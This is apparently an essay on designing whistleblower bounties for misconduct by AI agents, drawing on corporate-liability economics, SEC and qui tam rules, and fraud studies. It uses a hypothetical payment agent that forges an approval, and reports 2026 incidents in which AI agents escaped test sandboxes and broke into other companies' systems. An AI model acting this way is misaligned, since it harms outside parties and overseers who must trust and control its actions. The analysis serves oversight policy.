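# Whistleblower Bounties for AI Agent Misconduct When Operators Have Reasons Not to Look

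## Why an operator with money at stake may choose not to look

A whistleblower bounty is a payment to someone who supplies information that leads to a proven violation. Governments have long offered bounties for reports of tax evasion, securities offences and fraud against the state. Bounties could also cover misconduct by AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out tasks on their own, such as moving money, writing and running code, and dealing with suppliers. An agent can break the law or its users' rules, and the company that runs it often holds the only good records of what happened. A bounty would pay someone (the reporter) to disclose that evidence.

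The case for paying reporters starts from a weakness in the more obvious remedy, making the company pay when its agent misbehaves. Suppose a company runs an AI agent that pays invoices for a few hundred business clients. The company is the operator, and it is responsible for what the agent does. To win the clients' trust, or because a regulator demands it, the operator posts a stake, money it can lose if the agent breaks the rules. One day the agent cannot match an invoice to an order, so it forges the missing approval to make the payment go through. An adjudicator (a court, an agency, or a committee named in the contract) decides whether this happened and whether it counts as a violation. If it does, the operator loses some or all of the stake. In blockchain systems, where participants post deposits on similar terms, this is called slashing.

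Having money at stake gives the operator a reason to run a better agent, but also a reason not to find out what the agent did. An engineer who finds a forged approval in the payment logs has produced evidence that can cost the company that money. In the 1990s, legal scholars worked out when each reason outweighs the other for employers dealing with misconduct by human employees.

### Arlen's argument

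The argument dates from Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), a law and economics article about crimes employees commit on the job. American law traditionally held the firm strictly liable for such crimes, even if it had tried to prevent them or had caught and reported the culprit itself.

Fining the employer is not enough to deter employees. The state must also punish the individuals responsible, and in a large firm it can seldom identify them without the firm's help. The firm can audit, investigate, and report what it finds to the authorities, which Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, calls "corporate policing". Policing reduces crime because employees who expect to be caught commit less of it. But it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the crimes that still occur and punish the firm for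 them. If the expected fines from this exposure exceed those avoided through prevention, policing increases the firm's total expected fines, and the firm must pay for the policing as well. A heavier fine then gives the firm even more reason not to police, because it increases both amounts in proportion and so widens the gap between them.

A later article, *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997), narrows the claim by separating policing from preventive measures, which make misconduct harder or less rewarding without changing the odds that the authorities detect it. For the payment agent, a hard cap on the size of any transfer is preventive, while reading last month's logs for forged approvals is policing. Strict liability gives a firm good reason to install the cap but may discourage it from reading the logs.

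The argument needs one adjustment for AI agents. Employees avoid violations because they fear punishment, but nobody fines or jails an AI agent. Reading an agent's logs instead prevents violations by letting the operator find the fault and retrain, restrict or shut down the agent. The operator's calculation stays the same, because it depends only on how many violations the monitoring prevents and how many it exposes.

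### The $10m example

Suppose an operator has $10m at stake and loses all of it if a serious violation comes to light. Suppose also that at most one such violation occurs each year.

| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious violation in a year | 20% | 10% |
| Share of violations that come to light | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of losing the stake | 2% | 6% |
| Expected forfeiture | $0.2m | $0.6m |
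| Cost of monitoring | none | $0.1m |
| Expected total cost | $0.2m | $0.7m |

An operator who cares only about money does not look for violations. Monitoring halves their number but still costs the operator $0.5m a year more than not looking. The price of monitoring is not the main reason, because even if it were free, looking would cost $0.6m a year, compared with $0.2m for not looking.

A bigger stake gives the operator more reason not to look. At $20m, the total is $0.4m without monitoring and $1.3m with it, so the extra cost of looking has grown from $0.5m to $0.9m. The clients would want the operator to monitor, because paying $0.1m to remove a 10% chance of a violation is worthwhile whenever a violation does more than $1m of harm.

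The public record of forfeitures would also mislead clients. In a given year, an operator who doesn't look has an 18% chance of a violation that nobody learns about, compared with 4% for an operator who does. But the operator who looks loses its stake three times as often, so a client who chose between them by counting forfeitures would pick the one who doesn't look.

The incentive not to look is strongest after a violation has occurred. Suppose a clerk then notices an odd payment. If the operator ignores it, the chance of exposure is 10% and the expected loss is $1m. If the operator investigates, the chance rises to 60% and the expected loss to $6m. An operator that sincerely promised its clients in January to follow up every anomaly could therefore find in June that keeping the promise would add $5m to its expected loss. Arlen and Kraakman observed more generally that because investigation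 and reporting come after the misconduct, a firm may find it hard to commit to them credibly beforehand.

### Penalties that can fall only once

In *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, Hamdani and Klement (2008) describe a different way that very harsh penalties can weaken monitoring. They had in mind the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which was put out of business by a 2002 conviction that the Supreme Court overturned three years later.

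In their example, a firm has assets of 100 and two employees, each of whom will commit fraud if nobody monitors them. Every fraud comes to light, so monitoring doesn't increase the firm's exposure and Arlen's problem doesn't arise. Moderate monitoring stops each fraud with a probability of 20%, and extensive monitoring with a probability of 50%. If a single conviction destroys the firm, it survives only when monitoring stops both frauds, which happens 4% of the time under moderate monitoring and 25% under extensive. The expected losses are 96 and 75, so moving to extensive monitoring is worth 21 to the firm. If the penalty is instead a fine of 50 for each fraud, the expected losses are 80 and 50, and the same move is worth 30. If the move cost 25, the firm would make it under the fines but not under the harsher penalty.

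A firm can be destroyed only once. After the first fraud, a second costs the firm nothing, so preventing only one of the two is worthless to it. Hamdani and Klement get a still larger gain, 39, from a rule that punishes the firm only when both employees offend.

A stake that the operator loses in full at the first violation has the same defect, which can matter a lot for an agent that handles thousands of invoices. Suppose that violations occur independently, that all of them come to light, and that monitoring cuts their average number from ten a year to five. The chance of at least one violation falls only from almost 100% to 99.3%, which reduces the operator's expected loss on a $10m stake by about $67,000. If each violation cost $1m until the stake ran out, the same monitoring would reduce the expected loss by about $3.8m. Graded forfeiture is therefore the better design for busy agents.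 It does not solve Arlen's problem, because looking triples the chance of forfeiture in the first example, regardless of how much the operator would forfeit.

### When looking pays after all

Arlen's effect disappears when policing leaves the firm with a lower expected sanction than ignorance would. She proposes reducing the penalty for firms that police and report themselves. For a stake, that would mean remission, the return of part of the money to an operator who reports first. The effect can also disappear without any change in the penalty.

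Monitoring may prevent so many violations that exposure hardly matters. In the $10m example, it would have to bring the yearly chance of a violation below about 1.7%, compared with 10% in the table. That would be hard to achieve by reviewing logs after the fact, but easier with a monitor that blocks suspicious payments before they leave the account. Such controls are easier to apply to software than to an office. A larger stake gives the operator more reason to adopt purely preventive controls, as intended. A filter that costs $0.1m, halves the violations and leaves exposure at 10% breaks even at a stake of $10m and saves the operator $0.1m a year at $20m.

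An operator may also have reason to look if the violation is likely to come out anyway. Looking would cost less than not looking if outsiders exposed more than 35% of violations at an operator that did not look, and exposure at an operator that did look stayed at 60%. The threshold rises to about 42% if outsiders also catch some of what the operator's own monitoring misses. Outsiders probably expose theft from a client's account often enough to meet it, because the client sees the balance, but probably not a forged approval on a legitimate invoice.

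The effect Hamdani and Klement describe grows when monitoring cannot eliminate wrongdoing and when people inside the firm are prone to it. They accept that in other cases the threat of ruin makes firms monitor hard, perhaps too hard.

Whether real firms behave this way is difficult to establish. Arlen herself said in 2013, in Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, that evidence of deterrence is very hard to find because researchers see only the crimes that somebody detected or suspected. The most direct support she offered was that outside counsel often advise a firm not to report itself when the government is unlikely to find out, a claim about reporting misconduct that applies only by extension to looking for it.

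Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, doubts that penalties are too harsh. On his reading of the evidence, fines seldom move a company's share price, companies rarely report themselves, and the law has granted leniency for compliance programs that failed. He holds that corporate liability can strengthen the incentive to monitor if leniency goes only to conduct that actually deters. The condition matters because raising trivial penalties may well get management's attention, but a higher penalty cannot by itself make looking worthwhile where looking triples the chance of punishment.

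### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, it emerged that agents from several AI companies had broken into other organisations' computers during testing and training. This was a rough test of the incentive not to look. No company had posted a stake, but each had a reputation to lose and regulators to worry about.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had first posted about the intrusion five days earlier, according to the timeline in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026).

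Anthropic's case is the harder one to reconcile with Arlen's argument, because the company kept looking and published findings that made its product look worse. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that Anthropic began to search its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It went through 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three break-ins by its Claude models, the earliest from April. The first two victims it reached had noticed nothing, but Anthropic still published the cases on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, it found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In September Anthropic also publicly withdrew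 part of its July explanation, which had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It now concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had misread evidence that their targets were real.

Meta and Google were less forthcoming. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta confirmed the hack on 5 August, but Willison credits the story to a scoop by The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google learned at the end of July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. According to Willison, it confirmed this in September only after the Wall Street Journal got in touch. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had felt the hacks did not require public disclosure. Its stated reasons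 were that the model had done the companies no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real target.

Scrutiny followed in August, when a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. In October the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds the Commission's response that it had so far only requested information and was assessing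 the replies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during tests.

Companies disclosed even though disclosure brought them trouble. This counts against any version of the argument in which a company facing a penalty always chooses not to look. A company's concern about the harm, or its wish to give its own account of what happened, can outweigh the trouble it expects.

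Anthropic's disclosure is weak evidence, though, about an operator with $10m on deposit. No fixed sum depended on what Anthropic found, since the AI Office's enforcement powers began three days after it published and their reach is still in dispute. The transcripts had also existed for months, but Anthropic began its search, which took about a day, only after a competitor's incident had made the subject public. Not having thought to look would explain the delay as well as reluctance would, and nothing in the published record shows which it was. This history also leaves out any company that never searched its logs, and further disclosure can't correct that bias because such a company has nothing to disclose.

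Much of what became public came from people outside the companies. Hugging Face found the intruder in its own systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester, reported misconduct by agents in its own trials. Independent researchers traced an attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to OpenAI's agents, and the Wikimedia Foundation searched its own sites and found more activity by those agents. Irregular, a contractor, had run tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all broke out. It was better placed than almost anyone to notice, but Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew of the open internet connection before the July review.

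Others besides the operator could notice the payment agent's violation, including the engineer with access to the logs, the auditor, the supplier who received money on a forged approval, and perhaps another company's agent on the other side of the transaction. They wouldn't lose the stake if the violation came out. But some of them would have to investigate at their own expense to find anything, and others would risk a job or a contract by talking. Anyone designing a bounty has to work out who else could see the violation and what would make them report it.

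## How bounty programs work and what a reporter weighs

An engineer who finds a forged approval in the payment logs can say nothing, tell a manager, or take the evidence outside the company. Under two American laws, people can be paid for taking evidence outside, and either law could be a model for a bounty on misconduct by AI agents. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays for information about securities violations. Under the much older False Claims Act, a person who knows of fraud against the federal government can file a qui tam suit, which means suing the wrongdoer on the government's behalf and keeping a share of the money recovered.

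Neither law would normally cover the forged approval. The payment company's clients are private businesses, so no government money is at stake. The forgery would probably interest the SEC only if it made a listed company's accounts false. A bounty for AI misconduct would need its own statute or contract, and its drafters would have to choose between paying for information and letting reporters sue.

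### A tip to the SEC

Suppose a sales manager knows that a listed company has booked revenue from orders that don't exist, and sends the SEC a tip. The tip must be voluntary, which means the manager sends it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the subject. It must also contain original information, drawn from the manager's own knowledge or analysis. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists these conditions and the usual reasons for denying claims, one of which is that the enforcement staff never received the information or didn't use it.

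The SEC alone decides whether to investigate. If a case ends in monetary sanctions of more than $1m, the SEC posts a public notice, and people who think they helped can apply for an award. The staff make a preliminary recommendation, and the Commission then issues a final order.

Awards in a case must add up to between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed an award of 30% if it expects the largest possible award to be $5m or less, which covers cases that bring in up to about $16.7m. It can award less if the reporter gave only limited help. In bigger cases the SEC weighs how much the information mattered and how much the reporter assisted the staff. It may pay more to people who first used their company's internal reporting system, though it doesn't require them to. It pays less to those who took part in the misconduct or waited too long, and in fiscal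 2025 it cut four awards for participation and eight for delay. Under similar rules, an engineer who spent another month collecting logs would have a stronger case but might receive a smaller share.

Some people can't claim a bounty. *Whither Whistleblowing?* (Engstrom, 2014), a comparison of bounty laws, lists the excluded groups as government agency employees and people who learned of the violation through legal or accounting work or an internal compliance process. The SEC's rules contain exceptions, but a bounty program for AI agent misconduct that copied the exclusions carelessly could shut out the staff who review agents' logs, the people most likely to find a violation.

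The manager gets nothing until the SEC has collected money from the company. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who had explained complicated transactions to its staff and pointed them to key witnesses, but it paid nothing because it had collected nothing. Successful reporters often wait years for payment. The SEC granted only about $60m in new awards in fiscal 2025 but paid out about $170m, much of it for awards from earlier years.

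### Suing without waiting for the agency

The sales manager cannot make the SEC act. A reporter under the False Claims Act has more power, as Judge Willett explained for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026). The reporter files the complaint under seal, so at first only the government sees it. The government has 60 days, or longer if the court agrees, to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the reporter can pursue the case alone. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. According to Engstrom, the reporter's share is 15% to 25% if the government joins and 25% to 30% if it doesn't, and the court sets the exact figure.

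Ronald Streck sued the drug maker Eli Lilly over the prices it had reported to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Biding Time*, the Justice Department declined to join the suit, but Streck won before a jury, and the Supreme Court refused to hear Lilly's appeal in May 2026. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Declines to Review $220 Million Drug Pricing Judgment* (2026) dates the suit to 2014 and puts the judgment at more than $220m. At the statutory minimum share of 25%, Streck would receive about $55m after twelve years.

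A reporter's right to sue is limited because the government can decline to join a case and later seek to end it. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, a company that ran sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, and sued over the trials' scientific integrity. The government declined to join, then later asked for dismissal, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be a burden to litigate. On 13 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that suit and of Jackson's separate retaliation claim against Ventavia. *Some Major Whistleblower Decisions of 2026* (Brown, 2026) describes another case, against Academy Mortgage, in which the reporter defeated a similar attempt by the government and won a $38.5m settlement. A reporter whose suit is clearly frivolous may have to pay the defendant's legal fees.

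People still use the law heavily. Brown, who represents whistleblowers, cites Justice Department figures of 1,297 qui tam suits and more than $6.8bn in False Claims Act settlements and judgments in fiscal 2025, both records.

Defendants now argue that qui tam suits are unconstitutional because private people who sue for the United States exercise power that belongs to the president and to officials appointed under the Constitution. In September 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, became the first to strike down the qui tam provisions on this ground, in *Zafirov*. *The Battle Continues*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that the Eleventh Circuit vacated that ruling on 1 September 2026. The court held that reporters who sue do not need a formal appointment because they hold no continuing position and so are not officers of the United States. According to Seyfarth's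 *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), four other appeals courts had already rejected the challenge.

The dispute continues, because the Eleventh Circuit sent two other questions back to Mizelle. One is whether qui tam suits interfere with the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and the other is whether they take executive power away from the president. Other challenges were pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits in September, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) notes that three Supreme Court justices (Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett) have expressed doubts about qui tam suits. Four justices must vote to accept a case.

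A federal law that let reporters sue in the government's name over AI agent misconduct would have the same problem. A program that only pays for information would avoid it because the agency brings the case. A private contract in which an operator promises part of its stake to whoever proves a violation would also avoid it.

Another reason to be cautious about private suits is that courts have hardly begun to interpret the rules for AI agents. Engstrom argues that the choice between the two models depends partly on how clear the underlying rules are, because private litigants who sue over vague rules end up shaping the law without democratic control. By that reasoning, an early scheme should probably leave the decision to prosecute with a public agency, at least until the rules are settled. But an agency that lacks the staff or the will may then fail to pursue a good report.

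### The reporter's calculation

Suppose now that a bounty scheme covers the payment company, and that the engineer would receive 20% of whatever the company forfeits. An engineer who weighed the decision coolly would report if this sum came out above zero:

*chance of success × share × amount forfeited + moral motive − chance of retaliation × loss from retaliation − cost of gathering evidence*

Success here means the adjudicator finds a violation and the engineer receives the bounty. Moral motive is the monetary value the engineer places on doing the right thing.

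If the company forfeits its whole $10m stake, the bounty is $2m. Suppose the engineer sees a 50% risk of retaliation that would cost $1m in career earnings, an expected loss of $0.5m. At a 10% chance of success, the bounty is worth $0.2m on average, so the engineer would report only if doing the right thing were worth more than the remaining $0.3m to them. At a 30% chance, the bounty is worth $0.6m, which more than covers the expected loss. The break-even chance is 25%, or 27.5% if the engineer also has to spend $50,000 on a lawyer and unpaid time. The SEC's presumption of a 30% award would apply to a case of this size and would lower the break-even chance to about 17%, excluding the lawyer and unpaid time.

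Whether to report therefore depends largely on how good the evidence is. An engineer with a complete log of the forgery might put the chance of success well above 30%, while a colleague who has only heard about it would be unwise to report for the money.

Reporting is also riskier than the averages show. If the chance of success is 30% and retaliation is equally likely whether or not the report succeeds, the engineer has a 30% chance of coming out ahead, a 35% chance of losing $1m and receiving no bounty, and a 35% chance of neither gaining nor losing anything. Few people with a mortgage would accept those odds for an expected gain of $0.1m.

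Smaller stakes make the bounty nearly worthless to an employee, because the career risk does not shrink with the stake.

| Amount forfeited | Bounty at 20% | Worth at a 10% chance | Worth at a 30% chance | Expected loss from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $2m | $200,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| $1m | $200,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $500,000 |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $500,000 |

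A $50,000 stake yields a bounty of at most $10,000. Even if success were certain, the risk of retaliation would have to be below 1% for the bounty to be worth it to the engineer. A bounty that small might still attract an outsider who can easily check the agent's work and has no job to lose, but it will not motivate an employee who wasn't already inclined to report.

Graded forfeiture has the same drawback. If each violation costs the operator $1m, an engineer who proves a single forged approval earns at most $0.2m. With a 30% chance of success, and assuming all the claims succeed or fail together, the engineer would need evidence of nine forgeries before the bounty outweighed the risk.

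A scheme could make the bounty less dependent on the forfeiture in each case by collecting forfeited stakes and operators' fees in a common pool and paying a guaranteed minimum from it. The SEC has a similar pool, the Investor Protection Fund, which is funded by sanctions and held about $319m at the end of fiscal 2025. But the SEC still calculates each award as a percentage of what the case brought in, so a reporter with a small case gets a small award. A guaranteed minimum would keep the award from falling too low in small cases, but the scheme might pay more for a report than the violation was worth.

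### Motive and the risk of retaliation

People report for different reasons and respond differently to the terms on offer, so the fixed sum that the calculation adds to the money for moral motive is a simplification. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, considered employees who report to clear their conscience, to protect others from harm, or to punish their employer. They argue that the best policy depends on which of these motives employees have.

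An engineer at the payment company who wants a clear conscience gets it by sending the report, whatever the adjudicator decides. Such an engineer may report even with a 10% chance of success. If so, the bounty adds little benefit for the clients, because the engineer would have reported without it.

Someone who wants to protect the clients cares mainly about whether the report will stop the forgeries. A program that reliably follows up on tips may attract them more than one that offers a larger share. A very large stake could even deter them if losing it would close the company and put colleagues out of work.

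An employee with a grudge would welcome that outcome, so larger forfeitures will bring in more reports from such people, including some about trivial breaches.

Whoever sets the bounty can't tell in advance which employees would report without it, and so has to offer everyone the same terms. The bounty matters most for employees who are troubled by what they saw but not enough to risk their careers over it. A bounty high enough to persuade them overpays colleagues who would have reported anyway. The money may also deter people who would have reported out of duty but don't want to be known for having done it for $2m.

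Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, weighs the reward against what the reporter stands to lose and the danger of attracting false reports. Retaliation is a large part of that potential loss, and it can quickly raise the reward needed. The engineer, with a 10% chance of success and a 50% risk of losing $1m, would need half of the $10m stake to break even, but neither the SEC nor the False Claims Act offers more than 30%. If the risk of retaliation fell to 10%, a 10% share would be enough.

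Protection against retaliation can therefore encourage reporting much as a bigger bounty would, without making it more profitable to invent a violation. Engstrom's comparison shows that both American laws let reporters sue an employer who retaliates. Reporters can also approach the SEC anonymously through a lawyer, but the False Claims Act doesn't guarantee them anonymity. Anonymity may be worth less at a company that runs AI agents, because if only three engineers can open the payment logs, the company can work out who reported.

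If neither the reporter's protection nor the evidence can be improved, the share needed to persuade someone to report may be so high that the clients would do better to spend the money on independent checks of the agent's work. A bounty is most useful when an insider has strong evidence and a fair chance of still having a career after reporting.

### What the SEC has paid, and why reliability matters

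The SEC's program is based on the idea that awards must be large enough to make up for a ruined career. The Senate committee behind the law wrote that whistleblowers often risk "career suicide" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). The totals below for fiscal 2023 to 2025 also come from Wang, and those for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, come from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*.

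| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Awards to individuals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600m | 68 | $8.8m |
| 2024 | $255m | 47 | $5.4m |
| 2025 | just over $60m | 48 | $1.3m |
| 2026 | more than $158m | 65 | $2.4m |

The SEC rewarded almost exactly as many people in 2025 as the year before, so the sharp fall in total payouts does not show that it had become less willing to pay. The awards were smaller, possibly because the cases behind them had brought in less money.

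SEC awards were erratic in fiscal 2026. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By 10 August it had awarded about $88m, nearly 90% of it to three people, so about $70m of the year's total came in the last seven weeks of the fiscal year. Of the 25 people whose awards it had disclosed by August, 14 received less than $500,000. Even if the engineer's claim succeeded completely, an award of that size would not make up for a lost career.

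Large award totals may be slow to return. In fiscal 2026 the SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095bn in monetary relief, of which it treated $235m as already satisfied in a separate action. If the remaining $860m all came from tips, and the SEC collected all of it and paid the maximum 30%, awards would total about $258m, less than half the 2023 figure. Successful related actions by other authorities could add to that.

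The published figures don't give a would-be reporter's odds of an award. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people. Excluding those, it made roughly one award for every 300 tips, though most awards were for tips from earlier years. It also denied awards to 275 people that year, nearly six for each person it paid. Many of those denied probably had weak claims, and an insider with documents should do far better than either ratio suggests. But it is hard to judge from outside the SEC how much better, and that uncertainty discourages people from reporting.

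Whistleblower Network News, which campaigns for rewards, relays warnings from lawyers and advocates that fewer awards could mean fewer tips. In 2025 the SEC still received about 15,000 tips, even without those from the two prolific senders, compared with 3,001 in fiscal 2012, the program's first full year. But the awards of 2023 and 2024 had shaped the expectations of people who reported in 2025, and the effect of fewer awards might take years to appear. Before 2010 the SEC had complete discretion over whether to pay for tips, and Engstrom says the resulting uncertainty helps explain why it received so few.

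Doubts about payment can change the engineer's decision. At a 30% chance of a proven violation, the bounty was worth $0.6m, compared with an expected loss of $0.5m. If the engineer thinks there is a one in five chance that the program won't pay, the bounty is worth only $0.48m and it is better to keep quiet. The risk of retaliation stays the same, because the employer may retaliate whether or not the program pays. A program that reporters trust to pay a 20% share can therefore attract more of them than one that offers 25% but isn't trusted to pay it.

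With a posted stake, the money is already on deposit, so a reporter does not have to wait for collection or worry that the company will become insolvent first. The scheme can also fix the reporter's share in advance and require payment as soon as a forfeiture is final, which leaves less to the adjudicator's discretion than the SEC's rules do. But the operator can still appeal, and every year of delay makes the bounty worth less. If the engineer discounts future money at 5% a year, the $0.6m is worth less than the $0.5m expected loss once the wait exceeds about three years and nine months.

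## Evidence on who exposes corporate fraud and what rewards change

The engineer's calculation implies that a larger or more reliable bounty will lead to more reports. The best evidence on this comes from corporate fraud in the United States, where economists can compare industries, courts and years in which whistleblowers stood to earn a lot with those in which they stood to earn less or nothing.

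### Who exposed the large frauds of 1996 to 2004

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how the big American frauds of the Enron era came to light. They began with 2,171 shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2004, because lawyers file such suits almost automatically when bad news lowers a company's share price. They kept domestic companies with at least $750m in assets and dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3m, which earlier research treats as a sign of a frivolous claim. That left 216 cases, including Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so these are strictly speaking alleged frauds.

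For each case they read about 800 news articles to find who had started the exposure, who was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom newspapers made famous. In 64 cases the company disclosed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152, alongside the figures from an earlier working paper with the same title, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007).

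| Exposed by | Published figures | 2007 working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 19% |
| Media | 13% | 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% | 16% |
| Auditors | 10% | 14% |
| SEC | 7% | 6% |

Employees exposed the most cases in both versions. The two versions differ most on auditors, by four percentage points, or about six of 152 cases. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and stock analysts exposed most of the remaining cases. Auditors and the SEC, which have a legal duty to watch for fraud, together exposed only about as many cases as employees did.

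Employees have an advantage because they come across evidence in their ordinary work, whereas a short seller has to find it in financial reports. Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information made a potential detector 15 percentage points more likely to expose a given fraud. The advantage disappeared when they gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, and the media's share of frauds exposed rose to 24%. A journalist can build a career on exposing a fraud like Enron's but not a forged approval on a supplier's invoice, so the people who already have the logs matter more for small violations.

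These shares cover only frauds that became public, which leaves out frauds that nobody caught and those that a company stopped so early that the public never heard of them. An employee share of 17% could mean that employees expose about one fraud in six, if nearly all frauds become public, or about one in sixty, if only a tenth do. The figure may also understate the role of employees, because an employee who secretly tips off a journalist can be counted under the media.

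### Health care, where reporters can sue for a share

Qui tam rewards apply to fraud against the government, which pays for much of American health care. Dyck and colleagues therefore compared health care with other industries to test whether money motivates whistleblowers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries.

The data offer little support for three other explanations of the health-care gap. Employees in regulated industries in general were no more likely to speak up, which counts against the idea that people in sensitive lines of work are more conscientious. Companies with flatter hierarchies, where more people can see what executives do, did have more employee whistleblowers, but the gap remained after accounting for this. Health-care companies also didn't face a higher proportion of frivolous suits, as they might have if the money mainly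 attracted opportunists.

However, the comparison rests on few cases. The percentages imply that about twenty of the 152 frauds were in health care, so fewer than ten employees account for the 41%.

It also measures the employees' share of exposures, not the number of frauds exposed. Suppose that without rewards 100 frauds come out, and employees expose 14 of them. Rewards could raise the employees' share to 41% in two ways. Employees could expose 27 more of those frauds before journalists and regulators do, which would leave the total at 100 and at best let the public learn of some frauds sooner. Or they could expose 46 frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which makes 60 out of 146. The data are consistent with both.

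### Court rulings that raised the reward

A cleaner test needs rewards that change for reasons unrelated to the amount of fraud. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found such changes in three federal appeals court rulings that made qui tam suits worth more to the whistleblowers who brought them. Each ruling bound only the trial courts in its own region. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit decided that the Justice Department could not veto a settlement in a qui tam case it had declined to join. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit let whistleblowers recover more than the damages they had initially alleged, and in a 2007 case the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far above the damages.

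Dey and colleagues studied 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012. They compared changes at trial courts bound by a ruling with changes at other trial courts over the same years. Courts bound by a ruling received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer, which adds about five months to an average of 409 days. The share of suits that the department joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. These last two figures are probably percentage points, because the regressions use the shares themselves. If so, the settled share would rise from an average of 18.5% to about 21.5%.

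The increase in filings was modest. The average court received 2.88 suits a year, so a 6.9% increase is roughly one more suit per court every five years. The rewards were substantial but uncertain. Multiplying the chance of a settlement by its average size and the reporter's usual share gives an expected payment of about $140,000, in the same range as the $200,000 the engineer could expect from a $10m stake with a 10% chance of success.

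Dey and colleagues conclude that the money brought in better information, because an influx of weak claims should have led to shorter investigations and fewer settlements. Their evidence that people filed more suits is stronger than their evidence that the suits were better. The Ninth Circuit's ruling affected settlements directly by removing a veto over them. As the paper acknowledges, it also gave the Justice Department a reason to join more cases to prevent collusive deals. Settlements and interventions could therefore have increased even if the reporters' evidence had not improved. Investigations may also have taken longer because the same lawyers had more suits to read, although the result held after adjusting for lawyers' hours and caseloads.

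The evidence supports two other explanations less well. Filings did not fall in other regions, which suggests that the rulings did not just draw suits from elsewhere, as they could have because reporters can often choose among several courts. Cases the Justice Department brought without a whistleblower responded significantly less, which is evidence against the department having become more interested in such cases in the affected regions. The main remaining weakness is that there were only three rulings, so some other change in the same regions at the same time could be mistaken for an effect of money. About 2,500 other suits from the period were missing from the data because they were still under seal.

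### Signs that companies committed less fraud

More suits are useful mainly if companies respond by committing less fraud, which is much harder to observe. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies that were already subject to whistleblower rewards before the SEC's program began in 2011 with companies that were not. Seventeen states had false-claims laws under which people could earn a reward for reporting accounting fraud at a company whose shares the state's pension fund held. The SEC's bounties were new for companies outside those portfolios, so if bounties deter fraud, fraud should have fallen more at these companies than at the others.

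The likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies fell by 12% to 22% relative to companies exposed earlier. The sample covered more than 1,800 companies between 2008 and 2014, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Berger works. In the $10m example, a fall of that size would cut the yearly chance of a serious violation from 20% to between 15.6% and 17.6%.

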